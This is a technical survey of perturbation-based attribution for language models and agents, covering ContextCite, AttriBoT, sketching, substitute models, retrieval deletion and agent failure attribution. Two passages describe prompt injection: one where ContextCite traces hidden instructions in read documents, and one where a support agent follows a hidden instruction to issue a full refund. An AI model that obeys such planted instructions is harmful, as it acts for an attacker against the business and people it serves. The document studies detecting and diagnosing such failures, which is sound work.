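Perturbation-based attribution needs a number to measure how the output changes. An urgency score is already a number, and a queue is easy to code as 0 or 1. If the support desk's software writes a reply instead, the user first has to choose a readout that turns the text into a number. The user can keep the original reply and measure how likely the model is to write it from the changed prompt, or let the model write a new reply and measure how much it differs from the original.

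### The probability of the original response

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. To score a passage in the prompt, the user deletes it, runs the model on the shortened prompt followed by the original response, and reads off the probabilities. The score is

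> ln p(response, given the full prompt) − ln p(response, given the prompt without the passage)

Suppose removing a passage cuts the response's probability from 0.20 to 0.05. The score is ln(0.20/0.05) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A fall from 0.0020 to 0.0005 gets the same score. This is convenient because long responses have tiny probabilities whatever the prompt contains. For example, fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.005.

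However, small changes in token probability add up over a long response. If the probability of each of 100 tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the score is 1.12. It would be only a little higher, at 1.39, if a refund amount became a quarter as likely and nothing else changed. A user who cares about the amount should measure the probability of its tokens alone.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the same log ratio without deleting anything. They average over all tokens that could have stood in a given position, weighting each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. This is a form of conditional replacement, so a token that is easy to predict from the surrounding text gets little credit.

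Keeping the response fixed can hide part of a passage's influence. Suppose a reply reads "You ordered on 1 March. The refund deadline was 31 March." If the user deletes the order record and measures the probability of the second sentence, the model can still infer the deadline from the first sentence, so the measurement understates the order record's influence.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that traces influence through the generated text. CAGE scores how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on the sentences before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, then multiplies the shares along each path and adds the products. Suppose the second sentence gets 0.6 of its score from the first sentence, 0.3 from the refund policy and 0.1 directly from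 the order record, and the first sentence depends only on the order record. The order record's total is 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the policy, whereas direct influence alone would rank the policy higher.

Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% for CAGE over methods that count only direct influence. Because CAGE drops negative scores, it can't show that a passage made a sentence less likely.

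### What a closed interface permits

The probability of a fixed response is available only if the user can get probabilities for text that the model did not just generate. Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to get from a model that runs locally, as opposed to one behind a chatbot or a vendor's interface. What a user can measure depends on what the interface returns:

| The interface returns | Possible readouts |
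|---|---|
| Text only | distance between old and new responses; how often the model gives a particular answer |
| Text, with probabilities for the tokens just generated | also the probability of a one-token answer, such as "yes", if the interface lists it |
| Probabilities for any text that the user supplies | also the probability of the original response |
| The model's weights | also gradients and internal values |

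Interfaces differ and change, so the user has to check which row applies. The second row is not enough for a paragraph-long reply, because after a deletion the model may begin with a different word, and the interface then does not return the probabilities of the original words.

A user who sees only the generated text can still estimate the probability of a short answer by counting. Suppose a model answers "approve" in 20 of 100 runs with a passage and in 5 of 100 without it. The estimated score is again ln 4, but its standard error is about 0.48. With 1,000 runs of each prompt, the standard error falls to 0.15. Counting fails for long responses because the model may never write the same paragraph twice.

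A user can measure a token's effect on generated text by comparing the responses before and after replacing it. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) do this for each token in turn, using the same idea as their test for changed answers. They replace the token with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, generate several responses for each replacement, and calculate the *energy distance* between the old and new responses. This is twice the average distance between old and new responses, minus the average distance among the old responses and the average distance among the new ones. It is close to zero if the replacement has no effect.

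The method needs only text and an embedding model, but it takes many runs. A twenty-word prompt with three neighbours for each word and twenty responses per prompt takes 1,220 runs, including those for the original prompt. The method also measures the effect of replacing a word with a similar one, which can differ from the effect of deleting it. If the nearest neighbours of "refund" all mean much the same, the word can get a low score even though the reply depends on it.

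### ContextCite: a sparse fit to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability of the original response to adapt LIME to prompts. They call the task *context attribution*, and usually treat each sentence of the supplied text as a feature. ContextCite works as follows:

1. Delete a random half of the sentences, on average, by keeping or dropping each with equal probability.
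2. Measure the probability of the original response and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat with new random deletions, usually 32 times in all.
4. Fit a linear model to the results with the lasso, and report its coefficients as the scores.

ContextCite gives every sample the same weight, so there is no kernel width to choose. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a linear model better than probabilities do.

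In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but the lasso can because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also explains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite theory under which the number of runs needed grows linearly with the number of relevant sentences but only logarithmically with the total. Going from 100 sentences to 200 would therefore add about 15% to the number of runs if the number of relevant sentences stayed the same.

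ContextCite was tested on two small models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for question answering and summarising. One test measured how far the response's log-probability fell after deleting the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. The other checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both tests. The second test somewhat favours ContextCite, because its scores are fitted to the same kind of deletion. The first is fairer to leave-one-out, which by definition finds the single sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most.

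#### Repeated information

ContextCite can fail when many sentences contain the same information. Suppose two sentences state the refund deadline, and the correct reply has a probability of 0.80 if either is present and 0.20 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Without the lasso's penalty, ContextCite would give each a coefficient of 1.39, splitting the credit between them as LIME did for "refund" and "reimburse".

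With ten such sentences, the response becomes less likely only if a random deletion removes all ten, which happens on average once in 1,024 samples. In 32 samples, there is a 97% chance that this never happens, in which case all ten sentences score zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few deletions to check the fit, but this check would probably miss the problem too, because the held-back deletions would also leave at least one copy in place.

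#### Influence and support

A high ContextCite score means that a sentence influenced the response, but the sentence may not support it. If the response is based on a misreading of a sentence, ContextCite can identify that sentence. A sentence that states a fact the model already learned in training may score close to zero. ContextCite is therefore a poor substitute for ordinary citations, but it is useful for finding text that should not have influenced the response.

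Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. For one type of attack on Llama-3-8B, the hidden text got the highest score in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack worked. In two much smaller tests on Phi-3-mini, the rates were 85% and 90%. In one of the misses, the model had refused to summarise an article about a town, and the highest-scoring sentence described a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the attack text was absent, so ContextCite had found a different cause.

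Deleting a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean. In "The parcel came on Monday. The invoice came on Tuesday. It was torn", deleting the second sentence makes "It" refer to the parcel instead of the invoice. The second sentence's score then includes the effect of falsely stating that the parcel was torn.

### AttriBoT: shortcuts for leave-one-out

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out as the target and look for faster ways to calculate it. They measured each shortcut with Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters:

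| Shortcut | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Caching | reuses the model's internal results for the text before the deletion | about 1.6 times as fast, with nearly identical scores |
| Grouping | deletes whole paragraphs first, then single sentences from the highest-scoring paragraphs | paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of their sentences' scores |
| Proxy model | calculates the scores with a smaller model from the same family | correlation of 0.94 with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 with 1 billion |
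| Pruning | uses the proxy to choose a shortlist, then scores the shortlist with the large model | the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten contained 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores |

Caching works because these models process text from left to right, so a deletion affects only what comes after it. In theory, caching saves about half the computation.

Grouping sentences by paragraph reduces the number of runs. One of the test datasets averages 41 sentences in 10 paragraphs, so plain leave-one-out takes 42 runs. A user who first deletes each paragraph in turn and keeps the top two has about 8 sentences left to test. The two steps take 18 deletions in total, and the last 8 use a much shorter prompt.

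Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times as fast as plain leave-one-out. In Liu and colleagues' tests, scoring a response could then take a thirtieth of the time the model took to write it. Scoring can be faster than writing because the model can calculate the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response in one pass, but has to generate a new response token by token.

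AttriBoT also matched ContextCite at recovering the most important sentences, with far less computation. But the comparison defined these as the sentences with unusually high leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite doesn't try to reproduce. The result shows that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out well, including its tendency to miss repeated information. If two paragraphs both contain the deadline, grouping may discard both in the first round.

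### Sketching: a bound that ignores the length of the prompt

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) that the number of model calls needed for leave-one-out need not grow with the length of the prompt. They give each part of the prompt a setting between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves it fully present and 1 removes its weight from the model's attention calculation. The output changes smoothly with these settings, so its slope, curvature and higher-order terms at 0 can be used to predict its value at 1.

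One backward pass gives the slopes for all the parts. There are too many higher-order terms to calculate separately, so each call measures their combined effect in one random direction. Averaging over several directions gives an estimate for each part. The algorithm calculates the exact value for the parts where these estimates are least reliable.

If ε sets the size of the acceptable error, the number of calls is at most proportional to

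$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This is about 215 for ε = 0.01 and 2,630 for ε = 0.001, each multiplied by an unspecified constant. Plain leave-one-out on a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs 100,001 runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of calls can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee holds only if the model is *stable*, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough. Each call must also calculate derivatives through the model, which takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires the weights, so closed models are ruled out.

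Liaw and colleagues' experiment used a model with 1 billion parameters and one prompt with 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They calculated the effect of that passage exactly and estimated the effects of the other eleven from eight random directions per trial. The higher-order terms did shrink, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier type of sketch. They acknowledge that with only 12 passages, deleting each one in turn may be faster. The experiment supports the stability assumption for one short prompt, but not yet for the long prompts where the bound would save the most computation.

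### Explaining a substitute for a closed model

If a closed model's interface returns only text, a user can get one response from it and calculate the attribution with an open model. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) does this with gpt-4o-mini as the closed model and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters as the substitute. The substitute calculates the probability of the fixed response under many altered prompts, and a regression like LIME's turns the results into scores. The regression gives more weight to altered prompts that are closer to the original, using a distance based on the substitute's token embeddings.

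The RoPE-LIME paper compares its method with gSMILE, which sends every altered prompt to the closed model and compares the generated texts. Both methods used 60 altered prompts for each of 50 quiz questions, in which people had marked the five most influential words. Each method was scored on the chance that it ranked a marked word above an unmarked one. A random ranking would score 0.5; RoPE-LIME scored 0.563 and gSMILE 0.431.

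RoPE-LIME therefore did better with one call to the closed model than gSMILE did with dozens, but it was only slightly better than chance. The test also can't show which method explains gpt-4o-mini more faithfully, because the marks record which words people considered influential, and an open model could agree with people more often than the closed model does.

A substitute gives wrong scores wherever the two models use the prompt differently. Suppose the closed model learned a company's refund deadline in training and the substitute did not. Deleting the refund policy from the prompt makes the response much less likely under the substitute, so the policy gets a high score, even though the closed model would have given the same response without it. Liu and colleagues found that substitutes worked somewhat less well when they came from a different developer than the target model, which suggests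 that the risk is greater across model families. Users of a closed model often have no model from the same family to use as a substitute.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes a substitute for a closed model, trained on that model's responses. A small network learns to give real pairs of prompt and response a better score than mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the response and leave out those that fit it badly. Training takes 20,000 queries to the closed model, but explanations after that need no further queries.

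The paper compares this with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so the training starts to save queries after 20 prompts. The saving is much smaller when compared with leave-one-out. The test prompts had about 15 sentences, for which leave-one-out takes 16 runs if each prompt needs only one response, so the training would start to save queries only after 1,250 prompts.

The faithfulness test reran the model being explained, unlike the test of RoPE-LIME. It measured how well the model preserved a chosen sentence from its response when given only the selected prompt sentences, minus how well it did so without them. The table shows this difference for Llama-3.1-8B with three readouts. In the first, a separate model judges whether the new response implies the original sentence.

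| Method | Implied by the new response | Similarity in meaning | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained substitute | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Prompt sentences that share words with the response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The trained substitute clearly beat random selection, so it had learned something about the model. Its rank among the other methods depended on the readout. Word matching was by far the best method for log-probability, which favours text that preserves the exact wording, but it came third when the test measured only whether the meaning survived. The paper ran this test on two open models. For gpt-4o-mini, the only closed model it tried to explain, it checked whether the selected sentences agreed with other language models' judgements, which tests plausibility.

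A few queries to the deployed model can catch the worst errors. The user can generate perhaps twenty replies with the substitute's top-ranked passage and twenty without it, and see whether the two sets differ. If they don't, the passage mattered to the substitute but probably not much to the deployed model, unless another passage contains the same information.

### Deleting a document before or after retrieval

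In many systems, a retrieval stage searches a collection of documents, called an *index*, and puts the best matches into the prompt. A user can delete a document from the prompt after retrieval or from the index before retrieval. If the user deletes it from the index, the next-best match takes its place in the prompt.

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a coat, and the support desk's system retrieves two documents for the prompt. The refund policy ranks first and the delivery policy second. A page of common questions ranks third, so the system leaves it out. The system replies "30 days", and the readout is the probability of those words.

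| Deleted document | Documents in the prompt | Probability of "30 days" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | refund policy, delivery policy | 0.80 | – |
| Refund policy, from the prompt | delivery policy | 0.05 | ln 16 = 2.77 |
| Refund policy, from the index, if the questions page also gives 30 days | delivery policy, questions page | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Refund policy, from the index, if the questions page is out of date and gives 14 days | delivery policy, questions page | 0.01 | ln 80 = 4.38 |

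The model and the original prompt are the same in every row. Deleting the policy from the prompt tests whether the model used it to write this reply, and it did. Deleting it from the index tests whether the reply would have been different if the company had never stored the policy, which depends on a page that was not in the original prompt.

An engineer who wants to know where a wrong deadline came from needs the first kind of deletion. ContextCite and AttriBoT, as published, use this kind, deleting text only from the prompt. A team deciding whether to remove an old document needs the second kind. From a score of 2.77, the team might conclude that removing the policy would be disastrous when a duplicate would replace it, or might underestimate the harm if the replacement is wrong.

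This also changes which documents are redundant. In the third row, the refund policy and the questions page are interchangeable, like "refund" and "reimburse", but only because retrieval swaps one for the other. In the original prompt, the policy is the only source of the deadline.

If a system retrieves two documents and ranks each document independently of the rest, leave-one-out for the whole index needs only three runs of the model, even if the index contains a million documents. The model runs once on the intact prompt and once for the deletion of each retrieved document. Deleting any other document leaves the prompt unchanged, so that document scores zero. The user doesn't have to edit the live index, because a single search for the top three documents shows which one would move up after a deletion.

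This shortcut fails in some systems. With TF-IDF, for example, removing one document changes how rare some words are, which can slightly change the ranking of the other documents. Many systems also divide documents into passages, so removing one document may open several places in the prompt, and the user has to retrieve enough extra passages to fill them.

The readout needs more care when another document replaces the one removed. Suppose the original reply quoted the refund policy word for word, and the questions page gives the same deadline in different words. The probability of the full reply could fall sharply, even though the customer would still learn that they have 30 days. Measuring only the probability of "30 days", or generating new replies and checking the deadline in each, avoids counting a change of wording as a change of answer.

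## Systems of several models and agents

An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as calling a tool, and uses the result to choose the next one. Changing one word of a request can change the agent's first action, and the agent then bases every later choice on a different history of actions and results.

Suppose the support desk replaces its pipeline with an agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and write replies. Given "Please refund order 512", it looks up the order, issues the refund and confirms it. Without "512", it may ask for an order number and stop. The two runs then have different numbers of steps, so a user can compare their outcomes but can't match their steps one to one. As *CausalFlow* (2026) notes, changing one step also means rerunning all the later steps.

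The environment may also have changed between runs. If the first run actually issued the refund, the order will already be refunded when the second run begins. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, it may read notes from the first run during the second.

### Restoring the starting point

Rerunning an agent from the middle of a task requires a saved copy of everything that can affect what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that such a copy can easily be incomplete. They saved 24 states from an agent benchmark in which tools fail at random. They then continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

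Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were identical, but they lacked the current position in the stream of random numbers that determined which tool calls would fail. Restoring that position removed every difference.

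Comparing the copies with one another or checking the final result, which never changed, would have missed this problem. A model might have reacted to a failed call differently from the script, but the experiment didn't measure that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend continuing the unaltered case from the saved state first and reporting how often it matches the original run.

The user also has to decide how far back to restart the run. Suppose the agent wrongly cancelled an order, and the user deletes the cancellation from the agent's history but leaves the order cancelled. The agent now faces a situation that no real run would produce. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the user has to restart from a point before the cancellation.

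### QUIVER: gradual drift and switches of path

*QUIVER* measures how changes spread through a graph of language-model calls. It records each stage's output and calculates the distance between the outputs of two runs, using a measure suited to the output type. The distance is 0 or 1 for categories and is based on embeddings for text. For sets of documents, it is the share that the two sets don't have in common.

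The *sensitivity* of a link between two stages is the average change in the later stage's output divided by the change in the earlier one's. A value above 1 means the link amplifies changes. Sensitivities multiply along a path, much like the rates in a stage-by-stage explanation. In one of the two production systems tested, a path ran from the query rewriter to the search stage, then to the planner, and then to the writer of the reply. Its three links had sensitivities of 1.128, 0.295 and 1.069, and their product, 0.356, is close to the 0.366 measured from end to end.

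These averages can mislead. For the link from the rewriter to the search stage, the median was 0.65, so most changes shrank, but a minority grew by up to about seven times. *QUIVER* therefore also reports how much more often a later stage changes when the earlier one has changed. For this link the difference was 99 percentage points, so almost any rewording changed the search results, even if only slightly.

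A change can also send the run down another path, so *QUIVER* separates differences in content from differences in which decisions a run made and how often each stage ran. System P has a planner that can loop up to five times. System Q runs a fast and a slow planner in parallel and then chooses between a short route and a longer one. *QUIVER* compared pairs of runs on the *same* input, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed:

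| Difference between two runs | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Different branch or loop decisions | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Different set of stages | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Some stage ran a different number of times | 3.3% | 23.7% |

If a typical twenty-word message behaves like System P's inputs, an occlusion test that deletes each word in turn and compares the result with the intact run would show two or three switches of path even if no word had any effect. In System Q, there would be about five. A single switch after deleting "refund" is therefore weak evidence that the deletion caused it.

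*QUIVER* then deliberately changed the outputs of early stages in System P. Swapping the rewriter's prompt changed the decision in 37.5% of pairs, and flipping the message-type label changed it in 36.5%. The flipped label altered the planner's output substantially, whereas the new prompt often changed it by a distance of only about 0.01 but flipped one category, which was enough to change the route. A user who measured only the similarity of the planner's text would have missed the cause.

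The paper takes the rise from 12.9% to 37.5% as confirmation that early changes cause switches of path. They probably do, but the size of the rise is hard to interpret because the deliberate changes used 115 messages chosen for being close to a decision boundary, which may switch more often than average even without interference. The rewriter's estimated threshold, a distance of about 0.25, is also uncertain because most of the new prompts changed its output by about 0.7 and few changes were below 0.4. Smaller changes might cause switches too.

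*QUIVER* scores links between stages, not words in a request. It suggests that word attribution in a branching system would work better with the choice of path measured separately and each run repeated often enough to distinguish the effect of changing a word from the system's own switching between paths.

### Which step caused the failure?

When an agent fails, its developer usually wants to know which step to fix. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a common measure, which applies occlusion to steps instead of words. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out that the step where the failure appears may not be the one to fix.

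Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call caused the harm, but it only carried out a decision the agent had made in the previous step.

Shah's method keeps the steps before step *k* as recorded, resamples step *k* from the model and runs the agent to the end. Repeating this many times shows how much the rate of bad outcomes changes. Resampling an early step also resamples every later one, so an irrelevant early step can look important. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step at which resampling still makes a clear difference, after which the outcome is settled.

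This rule finds one step, but sometimes two share the blame. Shah built a simulated agent that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. If a coalition is the set of steps held as they were in the failed run, the failure rates are:

| Steps held as recorded | Rate of failure |
|---|---|
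| neither | 0.09 |
| either one | 0.30 |
| both | 1.00 |

Choosing the first step again, and the second along with it, lowers the failure rate from 1.00 to 0.09, a drop of 0.91. Choosing only the second step again lowers it to 0.30, a drop of 0.70. The two drops add up to 1.61, far more than the total drop of 0.91. The Shapley value for each step is ((0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30))/2 = 0.455, and Shah's sampling estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

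In this method, the model chooses an "absent" step afresh, so every coalition has a value. But some coalitions may combine actions that don't fit together. For example, the model may choose the lookup step again and find a different order, while the recorded refund for order 512 stays in place. Marginal replacement has the same problem with table columns. Shah tested the attributions only on simulated agents with known causes and left tools with real side effects out of scope.

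### Can SHAP score an agent's components?

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that SHAP is fundamentally unsuited to agentic systems. SHAP requires a value for every coalition of components. If an agent consists of perception, planning, reasoning and tool use, and each component depends on the ones before it, most coalitions are "either undefined or trivially unsuccessful". They also argue that the components' effects multiply rather than add, so the system's performance can't be broken down into separate contributions.

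This argument is about attribution to *components*, which measures how much the planner or the tools add to the system. Attribution to *inputs* is used to find which words in the customer's message led to this refund. Deleting words leaves every component in place, and the agent can respond to any remaining text, even an empty message, so every coalition is defined. Changing paths, side effects and the number of runs still make inputs hard to explain, but the reason Zhu and colleagues give does not apply.

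For components, the point about multiplication is mistaken. The Shapley value doesn't require additive effects. Suppose an agent's success rate is its planner's reliability times its tool caller's. An old planner has a reliability of 0.6 and a new one 0.9, while an old tool caller has 0.4 and a new one 0.8:

| Version in use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| both old | 0.24 |
| new planner only | 0.36 |
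| new tool caller only | 0.48 |
| both new | 0.72 |

The new planner gets (0.12 + 0.24)/2 = 0.18, and the new tool caller gets (0.24 + 0.36)/2 = 0.30. The scores add up to the improvement of 0.48, and the tool caller, which mattered more, gets the higher score.

A better objection is that some coalitions always fail. Suppose the agent succeeds only if all *n* components are present. Whichever component joins last gets all the credit, and each is last in 1/*n* of the orders, so each scores 1/*n*. With four components, each scores 0.25. These scores are well defined, but they would be the same for any system that needs all four of its components, so a developer can't use them to decide which one to improve.

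A coalition that leaves out a component is undefined until someone specifies what happens when that component is missing. This is the same problem as choosing a baseline for a missing word.

#### Three ways to fill the gap

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study an agent with modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. When a module is "absent", a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, runs it, so all 16 combinations can attempt the tasks. The score for planning therefore measures how much better the tested model plans than Llama 3 8B does in this agent, not the value of having a planner at all. A different substitute could change the ranking.

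In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) switched off five components of an agent in different combinations: planning instructions, tools, working memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The underlying model stayed in place. Liu ran all 32 combinations with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The score, from 0 to 1, measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

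Combinations without tools averaged 0.043, compared with 0.204 for those with tools. Half of the combinations therefore came close to failing outright, much as Zhu and colleagues would expect. The Shapley values were still informative: 0.177 for tools, 0.028 for reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. An additive model accounted for 91.6% of the variation between combinations, so effects in an agent don't have to be multiplicative either. But these components are mostly optional additions to a prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about a robot that can't act without its camera.

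Combinations of components that rarely succeed can also bring a Shapley value closer to zero. On a set of 100 mathematics problems, the agent with all five components got 24% right, and without planning it got 42%. Planning's Shapley value was only −0.057, because it averages over many combinations whose accuracy was already too low for planning to reduce it much. A developer deciding what to remove from the existing agent needs the 18-point difference, which is an occlusion score. Both numbers are uncertain because each combination was run only once on the 100 problems.

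*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats individual tools as the players. An agent can usually reply without a tool such as a calculator, so every coalition is defined. With eight tools, the method used about 130 of the 256 possible combinations for each request. When Horovicz added irrelevant tools, the expected tool scored highest in 86% of cases. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original reply by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.

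*AgentSHAP* also calculates its scores from that similarity, so the removal test is partly circular. A tool therefore gets a high score for changing the reply, whether it made the reply right or wrong. A developer looking for a faulty tool should measure correctness instead. The method also can't show whether the order of the tool calls mattered.

#### Redundant memories and redundant agents

Redundancy causes the same problem when attributing to components as when attributing to words. *MeClear* (2026) considers an agent with two stored memories, either of which is enough to harm its answer. Leave-one-out scores both at zero, so a clean-up based on it would keep both. The Shapley value instead assigns half of the harm to each memory.

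A method's name may not match what it computes. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of agents with a reward it calls Shapley-based, but for each worker, the published formula takes the team's result and subtracts the result with that worker masked and everything else kept. This is a leave-one-out score, so redundant workers would get no credit.

### Credit from a single run

If rerunning is slow and changes the path, an obvious alternative is to work out the credit from what happened the first time. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a way to do this for teams of agents:

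1. Divide the final answer into the points that earn marks, each with a weight.
2. Have a language model trace each point back through the messages, recording which agent introduced, repeated or transformed the information behind it.
3. Find the smallest groups of agents whose contributions are enough to support each point.
4. Treat these groups as a value function, and calculate its Shapley values.

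Suppose agent B finds a key piece of evidence, agent C rephrases it, and agent E writes the final point from B's version. Two groups might look sufficient from the trace: B and E, or B, C and E. The method discards the larger group because it contains the smaller one. B and E then each get half the credit, and C gets none.

Jiang and colleagues first tested this on 50 medical questions, with three agents that worked on separate parts of each question. They ran the agents' combinations to calculate ordinary Shapley values for comparison:

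| Method | Rank correlation with Shapley values | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running all combinations | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Language model judges each agent's share | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Semantic method | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

The method came closest to the Shapley values while using a seventh of the calls. But Jiang and colleagues built this team to satisfy their theorem's conditions. Its agents didn't depend on one another's messages, so removing one couldn't change what the others wrote. Most teams of agents are useful because their members react to one another.

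A second test used four workflows that were more complicated, with 50 cases each. These had no correct credit scores to compare with, so the test measured how far the final result fell when false statements were inserted into each agent's output. The average rank correlation between the credit scores and these falls was 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones. It was 0.81 when agents were removed altogether.

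Among the exceptions, some agents contributed little content but could still bring down the whole system when their output was corrupted. Such an agent gets little credit in a trace of the successful run because nothing went wrong there. In the opposite case, two agents supplied the same essential information, so removing either had little effect, although the trace showed that both had contributed. Neither result is an error, because the semantic score describes who supplied the content of this answer, while removal measures how much the system depends on an agent.

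The credit also depends on the language model that reads the trace. Its mistakes included missing an alternative route to the same point and reversing the sign of marks for things an answer should avoid. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique correct graph, although they report that different models led to similar scores.

### Comparing traces with attributions

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches and conclude that agents need explanations based on traces. They first tested SHAP and LIME on ordinary classifiers of job advertisements. The word rankings were fairly stable under small changes, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a neural network.

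The paper's agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-search tasks. A language model read each trace without being told the outcome and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the state of the task. In the airline tasks, losing track of the state was the clearest warning sign. It occurred in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Agents that lost track succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. The drop is 36 percentage points; the 49% reduction given in the paper is relative.

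These rates come from few runs, and the counts are not entirely consistent. The percentages fit 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. The web tasks provide even weaker evidence. Choosing the wrong tool appeared only in failed runs, which the paper treats as decisive, but only two runs succeeded. With 15 of the 33 runs marked for this mistake, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run contained it even if it were unrelated to failure.

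Chaduvula and colleagues turned each airline run into six yes-or-no values, one for each rule, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They then used SHAP to score each value's effect on the prediction. Matching the user's intent had the largest average effect, followed by keeping track of the state and using tools correctly. They conclude that such scores can summarise many runs but can't show where a particular run went wrong.

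That is true of this setup, but the setup doesn't test perturbation on agents. SHAP explained a small model of the judge's labels, and nobody reran an agent with a changed request, document or step. The paper compares the labels with a summary of those labels, which was bound to contain less detail. Deleting parts of the customer's request and rerunning the airline agent would have answered a different question, and the paper gives no evidence on how well that would have worked.

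Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that trace labels, which are assigned by reading a finished run, don't show whether a behavior caused a failure or merely accompanied it. In the airline results, for example, incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents attempting more complex tool use make more minor, recoverable mistakes. Losing track of the state could likewise be a sign of a difficult task rather than the reason for failing it.

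A trace shows things that no attribution score can, such as which tool the agent called, with what arguments, and what the tool returned. A rerun can test whether any of it mattered. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history to support the claim with such a test, or with an estimator checked against such tests.

Reading the trace first can reduce the number of reruns. Suppose a run has ten equally long steps and takes two minutes. Choosing each step again 20 times, and continuing to the end each time, is equivalent to 110 full runs, or about 3 hours 40 minutes. If the trace narrows the search to two steps, this falls to at most 38 full runs, or 76 minutes. The saving depends on the shortlist containing the right step. On Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs, the best result Shah cites for language models picking the decisive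 step from a transcript was about 14%. Newer models may well do better. If choosing the shortlisted steps again doesn't change the outcome, the developer should test the steps left off the shortlist.
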